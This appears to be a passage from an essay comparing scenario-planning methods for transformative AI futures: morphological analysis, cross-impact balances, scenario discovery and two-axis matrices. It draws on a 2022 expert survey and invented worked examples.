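*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variation of this method to the future of AI. It uses 14 factors, including how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves, who develops it, whether countries race or cooperate, and how strong international governance is. Each factor has three or four possible states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper counts 47 states but lists 46, and the total is based on 46.) Alignment appears in several factors. Human agency is not a factor, although one possible "dominant risk" includes AI taking control of all decision processes.

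The researchers asked people to rate how likely each state was and how much it would affect society and security. They approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums about alignment, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. These were some of the average scores out of 100:

| State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of AI systems are the dominant risk | 74 | 68 |
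| Countries enter an AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| Leading companies in several countries have advanced AI | 66 | 56 |
| AI systems seek influence and resources | 65 | 84 |
| AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less | 45 | 88 |
| One lab or government programme has advanced AI | 38 | 75 |

The scores also formed two groups. In one, rapid progress went with centralised AI, an arms race and weak governance. In the other, slower progress went with more widely spread AI, cooperation and strong governance. These patterns come from people's answers rather than observed events, but they suggest that the factors missing from a two-axis matrix may be correlated.

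To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores for pairs of states, kept 1,120 pairs, and used a computer program to sort them into groups with similar scores. The user sets the number of groups, and they settled on four:

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inwards, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change:** technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
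- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** advanced abilities emerge from many AI systems that interact.
- **Emergence:** one centralised project makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

The stories are varied and include several things that an agency-by-alignment matrix omits. The likelihood scores are much less useful because they can't be probabilities. Respondents rated each state separately, so the scores for advanced AI in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, and in over 40 years add up to 151, even though only one of the three can happen.

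Averaging makes this worse because a pair of conditions can score as more likely than one of them alone, which is the conjunction fallacy. Human-level AI scored 51 for likelihood and a competitive race towards advanced AI scored 55, so the pair received 53. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered scores, while those with more expertise stayed closer to the middle, which may reflect caution as much as knowledge. The researchers did not intend to predict a particular path, and the survey is from 2022, so its answers about timing are now mainly of historical interest.

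### Scoring how factors affect each other

Morphological analysis shows whether two states can exist together, but not whether one makes the other more likely. Cross-impact balance analysis adds this by having experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. A computer then keeps only the combinations in which every factor is in the state that the others favour most. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and explains it in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023).

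Here is an invented example with three factors. Each factor has two states, so a single score is enough. A positive score favours the state at the top of the column, and a negative score favours its opposite.

| If this is true | AI is in many hands | AI is aligned | People keep agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is in few hands | – | +2 | −2 |
| AI is in many hands | – | −2 | +2 |
| AI is aligned | −1 | – | +1 |
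| AI is misaligned | +1 | – | −1 |
| People keep agency | +2 | +1 | – |
| People lose agency | −2 | −1 | – |

The +2 in the first row reflects the argument that a developer with few rivals has more time for safety work. The +2 in the fifth row reflects people's ability to break up powerful companies.

A combination is consistent if each factor is in the state the other two favour. This holds when AI is in few hands and aligned, and people lose their agency. The total for "many hands" is −1 − 2 = −3, which favours few hands. The total for "aligned" is 2 − 1 = +1, which favours alignment, and the total for "people keep agency" is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours losing it. If AI is in many hands and aligned, and people keep their agency, the total for "aligned" is −2 + 1 = −1. Alignment would then tend to fail, so this combination is ruled out.

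Only two of the eight combinations remain. In one, AI is in few hands and aligned, and people lose their agency. In the other, AI is in many hands and misaligned, and people keep their agency. Both are mixed quadrants, even though alignment and agency directly support each other in the table. The third factor, how concentrated AI is, outweighs that support because concentration helps alignment and harms agency.

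Which two quadrants remain can depend on a disagreement about one influence. Suppose an expert objects that a developer with few rivals also faces less outside scrutiny, and the team swaps the +2 and −2 in the "aligned" column. The two mixed quadrants then drop out, and the only consistent combinations are "aligned, agency kept" with AI in many hands and "misaligned, agency lost" with AI in few hands.

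This sensitivity shows the team what to investigate, but it also means that the surviving combinations aren't facts about the future. Weimer-Jehle lists as one of the method's limitations that it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. A combination that fails the test may be unstable rather than impossible, and a country could spend several dangerous years in it.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds futures that a simpler approach misses. Schweizer and Kriegler applied it to the IPCC's emissions scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012). They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented one type of very carbon-intensive development. A team that builds scenarios from only agency and alignment could similarly underrepresent some types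 of future.

### Starting from failure

Scenario discovery starts with a plan instead of a set of axes. Analysts build a computer model, run it thousands of times with different assumptions, and look for the conditions under which the plan fails. Those conditions become the scenario. Bryant and Lempert described a version of the method in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), and the online guide *scenario discovery* lists uses of it in climate policy and water management.

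Suppose the government wants its public services to be able to run without AI. In 2026, 20% of them can't. Growing use of AI adds between 2 and 10 percentage points a year to this share, and retraining staff removes between 1 and 5. The plan fails if the share is above 50% in 2040. The model also varies the number of AI suppliers, which makes no difference.

If every value in these ranges is equally likely, the plan fails in about 61% of runs. A program then searches for simple conditions that capture many of the failures. For example, the plan always fails if growing use adds more than 7 points a year and retraining removes fewer than 4, and these runs make up 46% of all failures. The team could loosen both conditions slightly to capture up to about 60% of failures, but loosening them further would include some runs in which the plan succeeds.

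The result is a scenario in which AI spreads quickly and retraining lags. The team has found the two factors that matter for this plan, and could draw a matrix with them. But the model is difficult to build, because no one has measured how a society loses its agency to transformative AI in the way that water managers have measured rivers. Without such measurements, a model's detail could easily hide the fact that it rests on a series of guesses.

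### The case for two axes

Supporters of the two-axis matrix can reply that people can remember and discuss four futures. Weimer-Jehle describes a 1956 article in which the psychologist George Miller concluded that people can reliably handle only seven interacting elements at once, give or take two. Later research suggests that the limit is lower. Ten factors can influence each other in 90 ways, so Weimer-Jehle argues that a group can't construct consistent scenarios by discussion alone when many factors matter.

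The same evidence supports keeping the final set of scenarios small. A minister can compare how a policy would fare in four scenarios during a meeting, but not in 153 combinations. The more elaborate studies also end with only a few scenarios. Kilian and colleagues reduced 15 million combinations to four, and GO-Science reduced 32 to five. A two-axis team, however, narrows the possibilities at the start, before it has considered as many.

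Simplifying at the start takes less work and is easier for outsiders to follow. It also lets anyone challenge the axes, whereas few ministers could challenge a clustering program. The larger methods seem worth the effort when a missing factor could reverse a decision, as concentration does for the two countries in "aligned, agency lost". For a first discussion, the team could keep its matrix and add a line to each story stating how fast AI improved, who controls it, how many systems compete, and which quadrants the country passed through.

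The extra work doesn't produce probabilities either:

| Method | Work involved | What it would still need for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no table | Sorting 32 rows for five questions | How likely each row is |
| Morphological analysis | Checking 90 pairs for five factors with three states | How likely each surviving combination is |
| Cross-impact balances | Scoring 180 influences for the same factors | How likely each consistent combination is, and how long the others could last |
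| Scenario discovery | Building a model and running it thousands of times | How likely each assumption is |
| Paired scenarios | Writing 16 stories for four AI and four social scenarios | How likely each society is, and each AI scenario within it |

The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on the range of assumptions the analysts choose to test, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. The plan failed in 61% of runs when the analysts assumed that AI use adds between 2 and 10 points a year. If they had changed only that range, to between 2 and 6 points, the plan would have failed in about 26% of runs.

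More factors make probabilities harder to estimate. A team needs only three probabilities to fill in a two-by-two matrix. It would need 242 for the five-factor example unless it assumed some factors were independent or excluded some combinations. No expert could estimate that many with care, so the team would do better to ask for conditional forecasts about the few combinations that could change its decision.
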